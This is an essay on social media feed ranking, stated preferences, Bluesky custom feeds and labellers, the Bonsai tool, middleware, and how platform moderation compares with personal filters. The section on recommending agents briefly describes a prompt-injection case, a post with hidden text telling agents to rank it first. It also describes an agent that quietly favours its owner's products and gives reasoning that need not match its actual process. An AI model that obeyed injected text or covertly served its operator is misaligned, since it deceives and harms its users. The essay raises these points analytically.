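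Platforms can reduce this problem by asking people about a post after they have seen it, as Milli and colleagues did, because someone who has just watched a lecture knows whether it was worth the time. An aspiration can also deserve weight even when behaviour contradicts it, since a smoker can sincerely want to quit. However, the reflective self in the model correctly predicts what the impulsive self will do, whereas a person who asks for ten lectures and watches none has failed to predict their own behaviour. It would help to know whether people still stand by their requests after using the resulting feed for a few months. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether users of Alexandria would eventually go back to engagement ranking.

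Many people also haven't thought about what they want from a feed. Several of Alexandria's users had no particular values in mind until they saw the list. One noticed "obedient", thought of "trad wife videos" and realised they didn't want those. How a platform asks makes a difference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about their preferences chose the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. People who filled in a structured form instead chose their feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, which is not a significant difference. If users don't much like a feed based on a form, the problem may be the form rather than users not knowing what they want.

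Past feeds may also have shaped what people say they value. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, users who followed new accounts while X's algorithm was on kept following them after it was switched off. Someone who has never seen a patient political discussion online may not think to ask for one. This is a better argument for including some unfamiliar posts in every feed than for relying on clicks, which come from the same people with the same history, and only on posts the platform has already decided to show.

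These objections show that stated preferences can be wrong, but not that clicks are generally better. A platform that always followed one and ignored the other would make avoidable mistakes, so the practical question is how much each should count. One answer is to let the user decide. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that their system could treat engagement as just one more weight. In a simple version, the score would be

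score = (1 − s) × predicted engagement + s × predicted stated value

where the user sets s between 0 and 1. Suppose a celebrity feud scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for stated value, and a documentary scores 0.4 and 0.8. At s = 0.3, the feud ranks first, by 0.69 to 0.52. At s = 0.6, the documentary does, by 0.64 to 0.48. The order changes at about 0.45. Someone who thinks their clicks are a fair guide to their tastes can choose a low setting, and someone who regrets most of their evenings online can choose a high one.

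Users could also move the slider on impulse. A platform could prevent this by making any reduction in s take effect the next day. Users would then decide before a session, when they are most likely to choose reflectively, instead of during it.

The larger problem is that most people would never use the slider. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Neither figure shows how many people want to see like counts. A slider for s would settle the dispute only for the people who used it, because the platform would still choose the value for almost everyone else through its default.

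Researchers have little evidence on what that default should be. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, faced the question when they built a daily newsletter of Associated Press stories. Subscribers rated their interest in 14 topics, and the system merged a ranking based on those ratings with one based on clicks. The team found no news recommendation research that used declared interests in this way. Standard tests mostly measure how well a recommender predicts clicks, so they can't show whether its recommendations match what people asked for. The team still relies largely on reading the recommendations and judging whether they seem right.

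Overall satisfaction isn't much help in choosing a default, because most ranking changes affect it too little for companies to detect. A platform could instead assign different defaults at random, wait several months, and ask people in each group whether recent posts had been worth their time and how much longer they had stayed than they meant to. That would show which default suits most users, but not whether the posts they prefer harm other people.

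## Feeds and filters run by third parties

A platform defines the topics, trains the classifiers and decides how much weight to give a user's requests, even when its default is well chosen. On a few networks, users can instead delegate those decisions by choosing a feed or filter run by an outside person or organisation. This takes less work than writing rules, but the user has to find someone to trust.

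Third-party filters have a poor record on platforms that don't support them. Block Together once let Twitter users share their block lists, so one person's work could help many others. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) reports that the service lost this ability when Twitter stopped letting people export their lists. Block Party, which let people block or mute accounts and keywords in bulk, switched to a different product after Twitter began charging for access to its data.

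### How a custom feed works on Bluesky

The largest test so far is on Bluesky, a network for short posts with more than 45 million users. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that makes posts, likes and follows public, so outsiders can build services on them. Since 2023 these services have included "custom feeds". For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who make such feeds and two developers of feed-building tools, and collected data on 88,302 feeds in January 2026.

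Someone making a gardening feed for Bluesky writes a rule, such as "include any post with the word gardening or a seedling emoji", usually in an outside tool such as SkyFeed or Graze. The tool's server checks the public stream of posts and keeps those that match. Readers can find the feed in the "Feeds" tab of Bluesky's app (Suder, 2024, *A complete guide to Bluesky*). When a reader opens it, the app requests an ordered list of posts from the tool's server, then fetches and displays those posts.

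A third party that runs a custom feed on Bluesky controls retrieval as well as ranking, because the feed can draw on any public post on the network. The browser extensions that researchers used on X could only rearrange or add to the posts X had already picked. Bluesky still controls the interface, including which feeds it suggests to new users.

Three of the 24 creators ran their own servers because the tools couldn't do what they wanted. One recommends posts based on whom each reader follows. Another runs a community feed that has served a million people at once during major events. Most creators can't run their own servers, and some don't fully understand the keyword rules they use. SkyFeed hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024, so an open network can still depend heavily on a few developers.

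Feed developers can see which accounts use their feeds and what those accounts publicly like. Until recently they couldn't tell whether someone had liked a post while reading their feed, and they couldn't see the clicks and views that Bluesky collects for its own "Discover" feed. One feed creator said Bluesky now sends developers the same detailed data it uses for Discover, which makes "real recommendation work" possible. Zhou, Wang and Zhang still count access to data among Bluesky's advantages over outsiders.

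### How many people use custom feeds

About 44% of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median feed had three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Likes are a poor measure of use because people can read a feed without liking it, but the researchers could not see who had pinned or opened a feed.

Some feeds are much bigger. MySky, which ranks posts for each reader, had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. That is only about 0.13% of Bluesky's 45 million users, though many of those are probably inactive. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* advertises 12 million users but doesn't define what counts as a user.

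Several creators blame Bluesky for the low numbers. One said new users see the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages telling fans of a game about custom feeds, and admitted this was not sustainable.

The most-liked custom feed is now "For You", a personalised feed by an independent developer. Zhou, Wang and Zhang take this as a sign that the most popular feeds reproduce the centralised algorithms they were meant to replace. But the feed's popularity also answers a common doubt about delegation by showing that outsiders can build a personalised feed that people want. Users who tire of it can switch feeds without losing their account or the people they follow.

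MySky ranks posts for readers and lets them adjust the ranking. Its settings panel shows every stage, and readers can change where posts come from and how much each score counts. By default, it gives equal weight to predicted engagement and to how "constructive" a post is, for example whether it shows curiosity or reasoned argument. In describing the project, Jonathan Stray cites the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment he worked on, as evidence that such feeds reduce polarization, though its effects were small. A planned feature would let people describe their ideal feed in words. Bluesky itself is testing Attie, a separate AI tool for making feeds.

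### Labels, and what Bluesky still removes

Bluesky also lets outsiders run labelling services, which tag posts or accounts with labels such as "gore" or "hate speech". Users subscribe to the services they trust and decide what each label does. If a service labels a picture as AI-generated, one subscriber can have it hidden, another can get a warning first, and a third can see it as usual. The label has no effect for people who don't subscribe to that service.

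Unlike Instagram's sensitive-content setting, third-party filters let users choose who decides what counts as sensitive. Someone who thinks a service wrongly labels surgical training videos as gore can switch to another. Users can also report posts directly to the service they subscribe to.

The main difficulty in running a labelling service is the work involved. Hogg and colleagues say that early labelling teams struggled with the number of requests, and that some disbanded because of internal disagreements. Setting up a service also requires programming, unlike making a simple feed. Feed creators use labels too, to keep out spam or AI-generated images, so a labelling service can affect readers who have never heard of it.

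Bluesky still removes some content for all users of its app, whichever feeds and labels they choose, because a label can hide an abusive post from its target but not from everybody else. *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026) describes how the company removes posts and accounts, adds its own labels, and gives out strikes that expire over time but can lead to suspension, and how users can appeal.

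Bluesky was open about the code and data, but until October 2026 it sent emails only about its most serious decisions, and it usually didn't tell authors when it labelled their posts as adult content. It also had no way to contact people whose accounts were on independent servers. A new inbox in the app, still in beta, shows users the actions taken against them.

Bluesky can't delete a post from an independent server, so another app could still show the post after Bluesky removes it from its own app. This has probably mattered little so far, since Bluesky's servers held 98.9% of users' data in 2024.

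### Bonsai: a custom feed from a written description

Nearly all the creators Zhou, Wang and Zhang interviewed used keyword rules. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tested *Bonsai*, a tool that instead builds a Bluesky feed from a description in ordinary language. Bonsai replaces the platform's ranking, whereas a written request to a platform adjusts it.

Bonsai first uses a language model to turn the description into a plan, which the person can edit. The plan lists sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and short statements of what to include or limit. Bonsai then collects up to 100 posts from each source from the past four days, and checks for new ones every 30 minutes. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the person's statements, and Bonsai drops any post that scores 0.

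Finally, Bonsai ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, and gives each post points for its place in each ranking. The person picks one of four presets, which set how much each ranking counts. Suppose three posts are left, so first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. An old essay comes first for relevance but last for recency and popularity. A news item comes first for recency and second for relevance and popularity. If the rankings count equally, the news item beats the essay by 4 points to 2. If relevance counts five times as much as each other ranking, the essay wins by 10 to 8.

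Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Twenty of the feeds covered more than one topic, and 15 included instructions to filter something out. One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts. With Bonsai, this person could read researchers' posts about their work without their posts about politics, whereas muting an account hides both.

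Some participants also liked being able to press "like" without worrying about how it would affect their feed. Others said they followed certain colleagues only out of politeness, and were glad that these follows no longer determined what they read.

To check Bonsai's feeds, seven annotators each compared 60 posts with the instructions for the feed. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant and 16% as not relevant, and said that 7% should have been excluded. This is decent for a prototype, but it doesn't show how much Bonsai improved on people's ordinary feeds, because nobody rated those in the same way. The annotators could also judge posts only against the written instructions, which may not have fully captured what the person meant.

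Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought the effort was worthwhile, while five were satisfied after a few edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up or started a new one. One of the six had asked for posts by local people and by accounts their contacts followed. Bonsai had no data on either but suggested sources anyway.

Some preferences, such as a sense of humour, were hard to put into words. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to write this down when other people had to live through it. A button on the post might have suited this person better.

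El Malki and colleagues don't expect platforms to adopt the design as it is, because running a large language model on every candidate post costs too much. Using a cheaper model that copies the larger one's ratings, as CTRL-Rec does, would be one way to reduce the cost.

### The proposal for middleware

Custom feeds and labelling services are examples of "middleware", an idea that a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama brought to wide attention in 2020. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* addresses the economic, social and political influence of five companies, including Google, Facebook and Twitter. The group wanted competing firms to provide "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". A Facebook user could then choose a feed ranked by a newspaper, a church or a civil rights group.

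Fukuyama's main concern was political power. He told Stanford HAI that big private companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what information to amplify or suppress. His group began by studying antitrust law, as he recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, but he argued in a 2020 ProMarket interview that middleware would work better than antitrust remedies. Middleware would divide editorial power among many providers, so no single chief executive could decide what most people see.

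**Privacy.** A personalised feed needs data about its reader. On Facebook, it would also need access to posts that the reader's friends had shared privately, and those friends haven't agreed to give them to an outside company. Bluesky avoids most of this problem because its posts are public, but it has started to share some private information about what people read with feed developers. One of the two tool developers said they would prefer that nobody collected this information, and worried that somebody would use it for personalised advertising. Zhou, Wang and Zhang suggest that Bluesky share only totals, such as how many readers clicked on a post or scrolled past it. That would help a creator improve a feed for everyone, but not tailor it to each reader.

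MySky's developers say their whole system costs thousands of dollars a month to run, because it has to process every new post on the network. They offer to do this work for other developers. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicating the work, but many feeds could then depend on one supplier. Moderation is harder to share, because different labelling services are meant to judge the same posts differently.

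**Business model.** Most feed creators are unpaid hobbyists. The developer of one popular tool had about 150 donors and a single $1,000 grant from Bluesky, and donations stopped covering the server bills when use surged around the US elections. Graze lets creators sell advertisements in their feeds. One of the largest news feeds on Bluesky earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 this way in a year, and its creator donated roughly half of it. Advertisements made up about 2% of the feed's posts. This income is far too little to pay for professional moderation, and higher advertising income would give creators the same reason as platforms to keep people scrolling. Hogg and colleagues suggest that people might pay for a brand they trust, which would avoid this incentive, but there is no evidence from Bluesky yet that many would.

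If people choose feeds that match their beliefs, they may no longer see the same facts as other people or hear from those who disagree with them. Hogg and colleagues take this worry seriously and imagine a feed for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. They also point out that a platform's fact-checking labels reach everyone, whereas people would have to opt in to a third party's labels, and those who distrust fact-checkers presumably wouldn't.

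Most people don't surround themselves with like-minded accounts, even though they already can. This suggests that many wouldn't choose partisan feeds either, but it doesn't settle the question, because choosing one partisan feed is much easier than finding and following a hundred partisan accounts. Bluesky provides little evidence either way. Most of its custom feeds are tiny, many are about hobbies or art, and the most popular one is personalised rather than tied to a cause. Its users are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

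A related objection is that middleware wouldn't stop the flow of toxic content and might even increase it. Fukuyama's *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), a reply to critics, names five who argued this. Hogg and colleagues answer part of the objection by expecting centralised platforms to keep removing illegal, violent or threatening content for everyone. Middleware would then cover only the legal content that people disagree about. Bluesky works roughly this way, but the arrangement leaves the platform with more power than the original proposal might suggest.

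Bluesky users also have to trust feed creators, who can change what a feed shows without notice. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that a creator could secretly sell a popular feed to somebody with a political agenda. Publishing each feed's rules would make such changes visible, but spammers could then see which keywords to use. Zhou, Wang and Zhang instead propose showing examples of what a feed includes and leaves out. An automatic notice whenever the rules change would also help, and it wouldn't have to reveal the rules.

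### Agents that recommend on a person's behalf

In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue that middleware has mostly stalled outside Bluesky because platforms won't share their data on user behavior. They think language models could make that data unnecessary.

A conventional recommender learns what a post is like largely from who clicks on it, so it improves as it gathers data from more people, which favours the biggest platforms. A language model can read the post itself and compare it with a description of what the person wants. The quality of the recommendations would then depend mainly on the model rather than the number of users, so a small company or even an individual could run a good recommender.

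Lazar and colleagues go further than Bonsai and imagine an agent, a language model that can use other software and carry out several steps by itself. It would discuss a person's interests with them and store the result as text that the person could read and correct. It could then search blogs, mailing lists and several social networks, and combine what it found in one feed. Someone who uses X only because AI researchers post papers there would no longer need to visit it.

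Such an agent would probably still need some behavioural data. People can't describe all their tastes, which is why CTRL-Rec kept the base score. Lazar and colleagues cite Ramos and colleagues, who found that written profiles performed about as well as a standard ratings-based method. But some of what makes a feed good is hard to infer from the posts alone, such as which joke people with similar tastes are enjoying today.

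Agents also need access to the posts. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), which calls such agents "Attention Guardians", predicts that the major platforms will stop them from browsing on a user's behalf. It describes networks built on open protocols, such as Mastodon, as more promising. If the major platforms do block agents, the agents would help least where people have the fewest alternatives.

An agent also has to act in its user's interests, and it could fail to do so without the user noticing. One risk is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in text it will read. For example, a post about a diet supplement might contain invisible words telling any agent to rank the post first. Lazar and colleagues said in 2025 that no language model was immune to this.

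The company that runs the agent may also have its own interests, and could favour its own products or advertisers. It would hold an unusually detailed description of what the person cares about. A slight bias would be very hard for one person to detect. People might question an agent less than a feed, because they have told the agent what they want and it gives reasons for its choices. Those reasons are weak evidence that the agent is serving the person's interests, since a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

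Lazar and colleagues call the threat serious but "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That is reasonable for an agent that only picks posts, since platforms' rankings already serve the companies' interests. It is much less convincing for an agent that can also send messages or spend money, because a hijacker could do far more than promote a bad post. A recommending agent doesn't need those powers, so the simplest protection is to withhold them.

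Because the profile is ordinary text, a user or an auditor could also give the same profile and the same 1,000 posts to two agents from different companies and see whether one keeps ranking its owner's products higher. Users could leave an agent that favors its owner and give their profile to a new one instead of training it from scratch, although each additional company that receives the profile could misuse or leak it.

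## Which decisions suit the individual and which suit the platform

Even an agent that served its user perfectly could change only what that user sees. Suppose someone posts a false claim that a local teacher steals from pupils, and 10,000 people would normally see it. If the teacher mutes the author, the other 9,999 still see the claim. If 1,000 people filter out posts of this kind, 9,000 still see it, probably including those most willing to believe it. If the platform cut the post's reach by 80%, 2,000 people would see it, and if the platform removed it early enough, almost no one would.

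A filter can spare a reader distress, but it can't protect the reputation of a teacher attacked in a post, because that depends on what everyone else reads. Nor can it prevent the harm other people may do after reading threats, published home addresses or calls for violence. This is the main argument for leaving some decisions to the platform. Free speech can be a reason for platforms to act, too. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025) argue in *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* that unrestricted speech can silence people through intimidation. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, cite a Pew survey in which 27% of Americans said they had refrained from posting something after witnessing harassment.

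Filters may have some effect on other people. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people whose feeds hid toxic posts also wrote less toxic posts. But the Nextdoor trials found no such change, and people who choose a filter probably don't write most of the abuse, so somebody under attack can't count on this effect.

### Four cases

Whether to hide spider photos is best left to the individual, because a photo that someone with a severe fear of spiders may find unbearable harms nobody else. If seeing one spider is as bad for this person as missing 49 harmless pictures, the earlier formula gives a cut-off of 1/50, so the filter should hide any picture with at least a 2% chance of containing a spider. If a wildlife site applied that cut-off to everyone, it would hide many pictures that other users want to see.

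The platform still has to recognise spiders and offer a control that is specific enough. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) reports interviews with people whose sensitivities didn't fit platforms' categories. One said Reddit's "Not Safe For Work" tag could mean anything. Another said that asking TikTok for less of something tended to bring more of it. Audits suggest that such requests usually do reduce a topic. But someone who can't bear to see one spider needs the platform to treat the request as an instruction rather than a signal, because even an 88% reduction isn't much use to them.

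The target of a harassment campaign can't stop it with their own settings. Heung and colleagues interviewed 23 disabled social media users and showed them designs for filters against abuse of disabled people. Most participants disliked a design that used AI to rephrase insults more gently, and some saw no point in reading a softer version while everyone else could read the original.

On many sites, blocking an account mutes it and also stops it from seeing or replying to the user's posts. One participant blocked a harasser who was quoting his posts, to keep them from reaching the harasser's followers. But harassers can open new accounts, and one participant described a series of accounts called "I hate wheelchairs" that had reached number four. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) reports similar worries about fake accounts in a survey of 116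 people who had experienced abuse, although one person said that blocking an abuser "gave me a sense of security".

A filter that hides a death threat can make the target less safe, because they may not know to call the police or avoid a public event. Heung and colleagues therefore recommend that filters notify people of death threats. The platform is better placed to stop the campaign, since it can remove the posts and may be able to tell that several accounts belong to one person. It still needs information from the target, who often knows why an apparently innocent message is a threat. But a platform that relied on reports alone would miss many cases, because 51 of the people in the abuse survey hadn't reported what happened.

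False medical advice is also hard to leave to individual control, because the people most at risk believe it and have no reason to filter it out. Their decisions can hurt others too, for example when a parent gives a child a dangerous "cure".

In 2023, Facebook let American users decide how strongly it demoted posts that fact-checkers had debunked. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Facebook alters fact-checking controls for US users*, a Meta spokesman said users had asked for more say over what they saw. Instagram lists the same choices as "Reduce" (the default), "Reduce more" and "Don't reduce". MIT professor David Rand objected that letting people opt out "seems to really knee-cap the program", as quoted in the Shorenstein Center's *Take control to reduce low-quality info in your social media feed*.

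A few users opting out could undo much of a demotion's effect if they account for a large share of the views. Suppose, using invented figures, that demotion cuts views of debunked posts by 80%, and that the 2% of users who account for 40% of those views choose "Don't reduce". Their views stay at 40% of the original total, while everyone else's fall from 60% to 12%, leaving 52%. The overall reduction is then 48% instead of 80%, although 98% of users kept the demotion.

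An adult may have good reasons to read a debunked claim, such as wanting to answer a relative who believes it. If the platform only demotes the post, that person can still find it through search. For most false medical advice, demotion with a visible correction therefore seems better than either removal or a user setting that restores full reach. Advice to drink something poisonous is a stronger case for removal. Meta, by contrast, gave up these demotions in the United States, though its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* allows an exception for certain hoaxes.

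As in the phobia example, self-harm content may harm only the teenager who seeks it out. But the teenager wants this content, and a recommender that follows the request will supply more of it. Whether the platform should decide therefore depends both on harm to others and on whether the user can reasonably be expected to protect themselves, which is doubtful for a child in distress. The platform should at least stop recommending posts that encourage self-harm, even if the teenager asks for them.

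Punishing the teenager is a separate decision, and often a bad one. Someone who loses an account may also lose contact with the friends they talk to there. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey in which 11% of respondents had had an account suspended over such content. Of these, 76% said the suspension was harmful or extremely harmful to them at the time, and only 34% had received a clear explanation. The respondents judged the harm themselves, and the survey can't show what would have happened to them or their followers without the suspension.

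Even a gentle intervention can go wrong. Some platforms send a message to people whose posts have worried someone. Two-thirds of survey respondents thought such a message was helpful, and 28% said it would make them more likely to seek help, but half said it could make someone feel isolated or lonely. A platform could reduce harmful recommendations, offer help and leave the account open, without treating posts about recovery as encouraging self-harm.

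### What people prefer

Two surveys of American adults covered hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (Jhaver and Zhang, 2023) surveyed 984 people in November 2022 about posts with this content. *Bans vs. Warning Labels* (Jhaver, 2024) surveyed 1,023 people in May 2023 about whole communities, such as Facebook groups, that often contain it.

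| Answer | Hate speech | Violent content | Sexually explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Posts (Jhaver and Zhang)** | | | |
| Support removal by the platform | 72.8% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Support personal settings | 69.9% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Prefer personal settings if they can have only one | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| **Communities (Jhaver)** | | | |
| Prefer a ban | 45.1% | 39.8% | 28.8% |
| Prefer a warning label | 44.1% | 51.1% | 61.8% |

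Jhaver and Zhang conclude from the forced choice that people prefer personal settings, but the evidence is weak. With 984 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the results for hate speech and violence are compatible with an even split. People who wanted no moderation could also choose personal settings, because one of the settings was "no moderation".

The separate questions are more informative than the forced choice, which cannot show that some people support both options. If 72.8% support removing hate speech and 69.9% support personal settings, at least 42.7% must support both.

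Participants who thought content had more influence on other people were less likely to choose personal settings over platform removal. Participants rated how strongly each kind of content influenced their own attitudes and behaviour and those of other people. For hate speech, the average rating was 3.9 out of 7 for themselves and 5.3 for others. Each extra point of perceived influence on others lowered the odds of choosing personal settings by about 26% for hate speech, 25% for violence and 14% for sexual content. Strong supporters of free speech had 2.0 to 2.7 times the odds of choosing personal settings.

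Jhaver and Zhang say the public overestimates the effect on others. That may be true, but their survey didn't measure actual effects, and people may instead underestimate the effect on themselves. Either way, these results describe what people believe about harm, so a platform can't use them to determine which posts are harmful.

In Jhaver's survey of communities, about 90% of people chose a ban or a warning label over doing nothing. This supports platforms taking some action more strongly than it supports them deciding what everyone can see, because a warning label still lets people enter the community. The difference was clearest for sexually explicit communities, where more than twice as many people chose a label as a ban. Among the 434 people who explained their choices in enough detail, the most common theme was freedom to choose, which 143 mentioned. Another 82 worried that these communities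 would reinforce bad behaviour.

A much larger survey gives a firmer result about extreme hate speech. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 13,475 people in ten countries how to handle a post that attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, called for punishment and used the phrase "filthy animals". People could choose to do nothing, add a warning label, reduce the post's reach, remove it or suspend the account.

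About 72% of people chose removal or suspension, 21% chose a label or reduced reach, and 7% chose to do nothing. The published figures combine labels with reduced reach, so at most about a fifth favoured down-ranking. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. Who the post attacked made little difference in the pooled results, though Americans were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose removal or suspension when the post attacked someone's gender than when it attacked their sexual orientation.

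People's general views on free speech and harm predicted their answers in every country. Those who put the most weight on preventing harm were more likely to support removal or suspension than those who put the most weight on free speech. The difference was 11 percentage points in Slovakia and about 30 in Sweden and the United States. Political ideology predicted answers less consistently, with a 24-point gap between left and right in the United Kingdom but no significant gap in Slovakia or South Africa.

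Theocharis and colleagues chose an extreme example, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of people want platforms to remove every rude or hostile post. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) found limited demand for moderation of toxic speech, with stronger reactions to more severe language. The two findings are consistent if most people want a platform to act against dehumanising attacks or threats but leave ordinary insults alone. In the ten-country survey, four in five people overall, and 63% of Americans, also wanted a ban on speech that incites violence. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports majority support for restricting physical threats and defamation.

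Opinion about false information is similar, though support for restricting it has fallen slightly. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found that most Americans preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech when the two conflicted. AEI's *Declining support for policing online falsities buttresses an executive order*, citing Pew surveys, reports that the share of Americans who want technology companies to restrict false information, even if this limits freedom of information, later fell from 65% to 60%. Support for government restrictions fell from 55% to 51%.

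Few of these surveys offered individual control as an answer. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content*, for example, found that between 51% and 70% of people in eight countries wanted platforms, rather than governments, to have greater responsibility for content policies. Respondents who wanted users to decide could not choose that answer. Majority opinion also can't settle what to do about a threatening post, because the person it threatens needs protection even if most readers think it is harmless.

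### Objections to individual control

If platforms leave harassment to personal settings, its targets have to do the work of filtering it. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 users after letting them try word filters, switches and sliders. One used social media to relax at lunch and resented "engineering" it for free. Another felt very uncomfortable typing a racist slur into a filter. In Heung and colleagues' interviews, a creator described constantly adding new variations of the same abusive phrase.

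The work also grows with the number of targets. If one account abuses 200 people, each of them has to mute it. If its owner returns three times, with a new account each time, the targets need 800 mutes in total, while the platform needs four suspensions.

Better tools can reduce this work. FilterBuddy, a research tool that Jhaver and colleagues cite, adds spelling variants automatically and lets people share word lists. Many of the 24 interviewees were willing to spend some time on settings because their preferences were unusual. Such tools suit someone with a phobia, who knows best what to avoid. They only partly help someone targeted by abuse, because other people can still see it.

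Another objection is that people will filter out views they ought to hear. Several interviewees didn't want strict filters for this reason, or because they feared missing something relevant. Some people object to others having filters. But a right to speak doesn't include a right to every reader's attention, and people can already unfollow anyone they disagree with. A filter for threats or slurs doesn't have to hide political arguments that contain neither.

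Filters sometimes hide things by mistake, so people need a way to check them. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 German activists who had experienced hate speech to design controls for Instagram over three rounds of surveys. The activists particularly valued choosing what happened to detected hate speech, such as blurring it or moving it to a folder for later review. A folder lets people recover a wrongly hidden comment without reading every insult as it arrives. It won't suit everyone, since most of Heung and colleagues' participants said they would be tempted to look.

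The activists also wanted different controls in different places. For comments, where they could predict the abuse, they wanted to specify words, topics or examples. For the home feed and short videos, where they couldn't, they preferred more automatic protection, such as a "safe space mode". A single list of muted words for the whole app would therefore filter too much in one part and too little in another for many people. The activists came from mostly progressive movements, and in the first round they were told to imagine that the app often failed to remove hate speech. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much they would want these tools if the app removed hate speech reliably.

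Many people will never open the settings, including some who most need protection. Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees mentioned children and people who struggle with technology. A platform can choose a cautious default for them and still let adults change it, but outsiders then have to judge whether the default is a good one.

Companies may also use settings as an excuse to do less. One interviewee thought personal settings benefit platforms by helping them avoid accusations of censorship. Luther and colleagues warn that such settings shouldn't free platforms from their duty to remove content that clearly merits it, and point to cuts in human moderation. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer optional filters. Users spend less time on a site when it hides toxic content, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that they turned to other sites. A filter that few people use reduces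 time on the site much less than a cautious default would.

This justifies keeping platforms responsible but doesn't justify withholding settings. If a company introduces a hate speech slider and then removes fewer threats, outsiders should judge the two changes separately, because the slider may help many people while the weaker enforcement harms others.

### Paternalism and error

A platform that removes a post by mistake does more harm than a reader who filters it by mistake. Removal hides the post from everyone, and the author may lose an audience or an account, whereas a personal filter affects only one reader, who can turn it off. The platform therefore needs stronger evidence before removing a post than a person needs before filtering it.

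Moderation rules sometimes wrongly penalise the people they are meant to protect, such as members of targeted groups who use slurs for their own group. Heung and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI models rated drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of Donald Trump and white nationalists. Participants in their own study worried about similar mistakes with words such as "cripple". One said that platforms had treated her post as hate speech because it criticised an "able-bodied Savior". Several participants wanted filters to make exceptions for friends. A filter that the reader controls could do this, but a site-wide rule can't easily do so because strangers read the same post.

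The objection that a platform is being paternalistic is strongest when an adult understands the risk and nobody else bears it. For example, a platform has little justification for hiding lawful war footage from an adult who has asked to see it. The objection is weaker for false medical advice, which misleads people about the risk. It is weaker still for threats, because removing them protects targets who never agreed to them, rather than protecting adults from their own choices.

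### A common minimum with adjustable settings

These arguments favour a mixed design, in which the platform sets a minimum level of moderation that nobody can turn off and a default that each person can adjust. Jhaver and Zhang support a similar arrangement, in which platforms could ban less of the borderline content and give people personal settings for it. Most of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed also wanted platforms to remove the worst content, whatever settings people chose.

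Some platforms already divide decisions roughly this way. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore? (2026)*, a study of how creators deal with hateful comments, notes that platforms often remove severe hate speech automatically, so creators mainly make decisions about less severe comments. Bluesky removes some content for everyone and also applies labels that users can choose to act on.

The details matter more than the general idea. A version that followed the reasoning in the four cases might work like this:

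| Content | Minimum for everyone | Default | What an adult user could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat with the target's address | Removal | No separate setting | Nothing |
| A debunked medical claim | Demotion | Demotion with a correction | Hide such claims completely, but not restore their full reach |
| Posts encouraging self-harm | No recommendations | An offer of help | Hide the whole subject |
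| Graphic war footage | None, if lawful and within the site's rules | A warning | Hide it or turn off the warning |
| A photo of a spider | None | Normal ranking | Hide all spiders |

In the last column, people can add protection in every case except the threat, but they can remove it only where they mainly bear the consequences themselves. Facebook's fact-checking control didn't make this distinction, because people could choose "Don't reduce" even for claims that could lead them to harm others. For self-harm, a platform could apply stricter defaults to minors, whom some laws also require platforms to protect.

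Wording can affect whether people accept such settings. In 2021 the chipmaker Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool for filtering abuse from voice chat in games, with sliders for categories such as misogyny. Critics mocked the idea of choosing how much misogyny to hear and asked why the listener should have to filter it. Jhaver and colleagues note that the streaming site Twitch offered similar sliders without the same backlash, perhaps because people there chose how much to filter out rather than how much to hear. Both kinds of slider can produce the same result.

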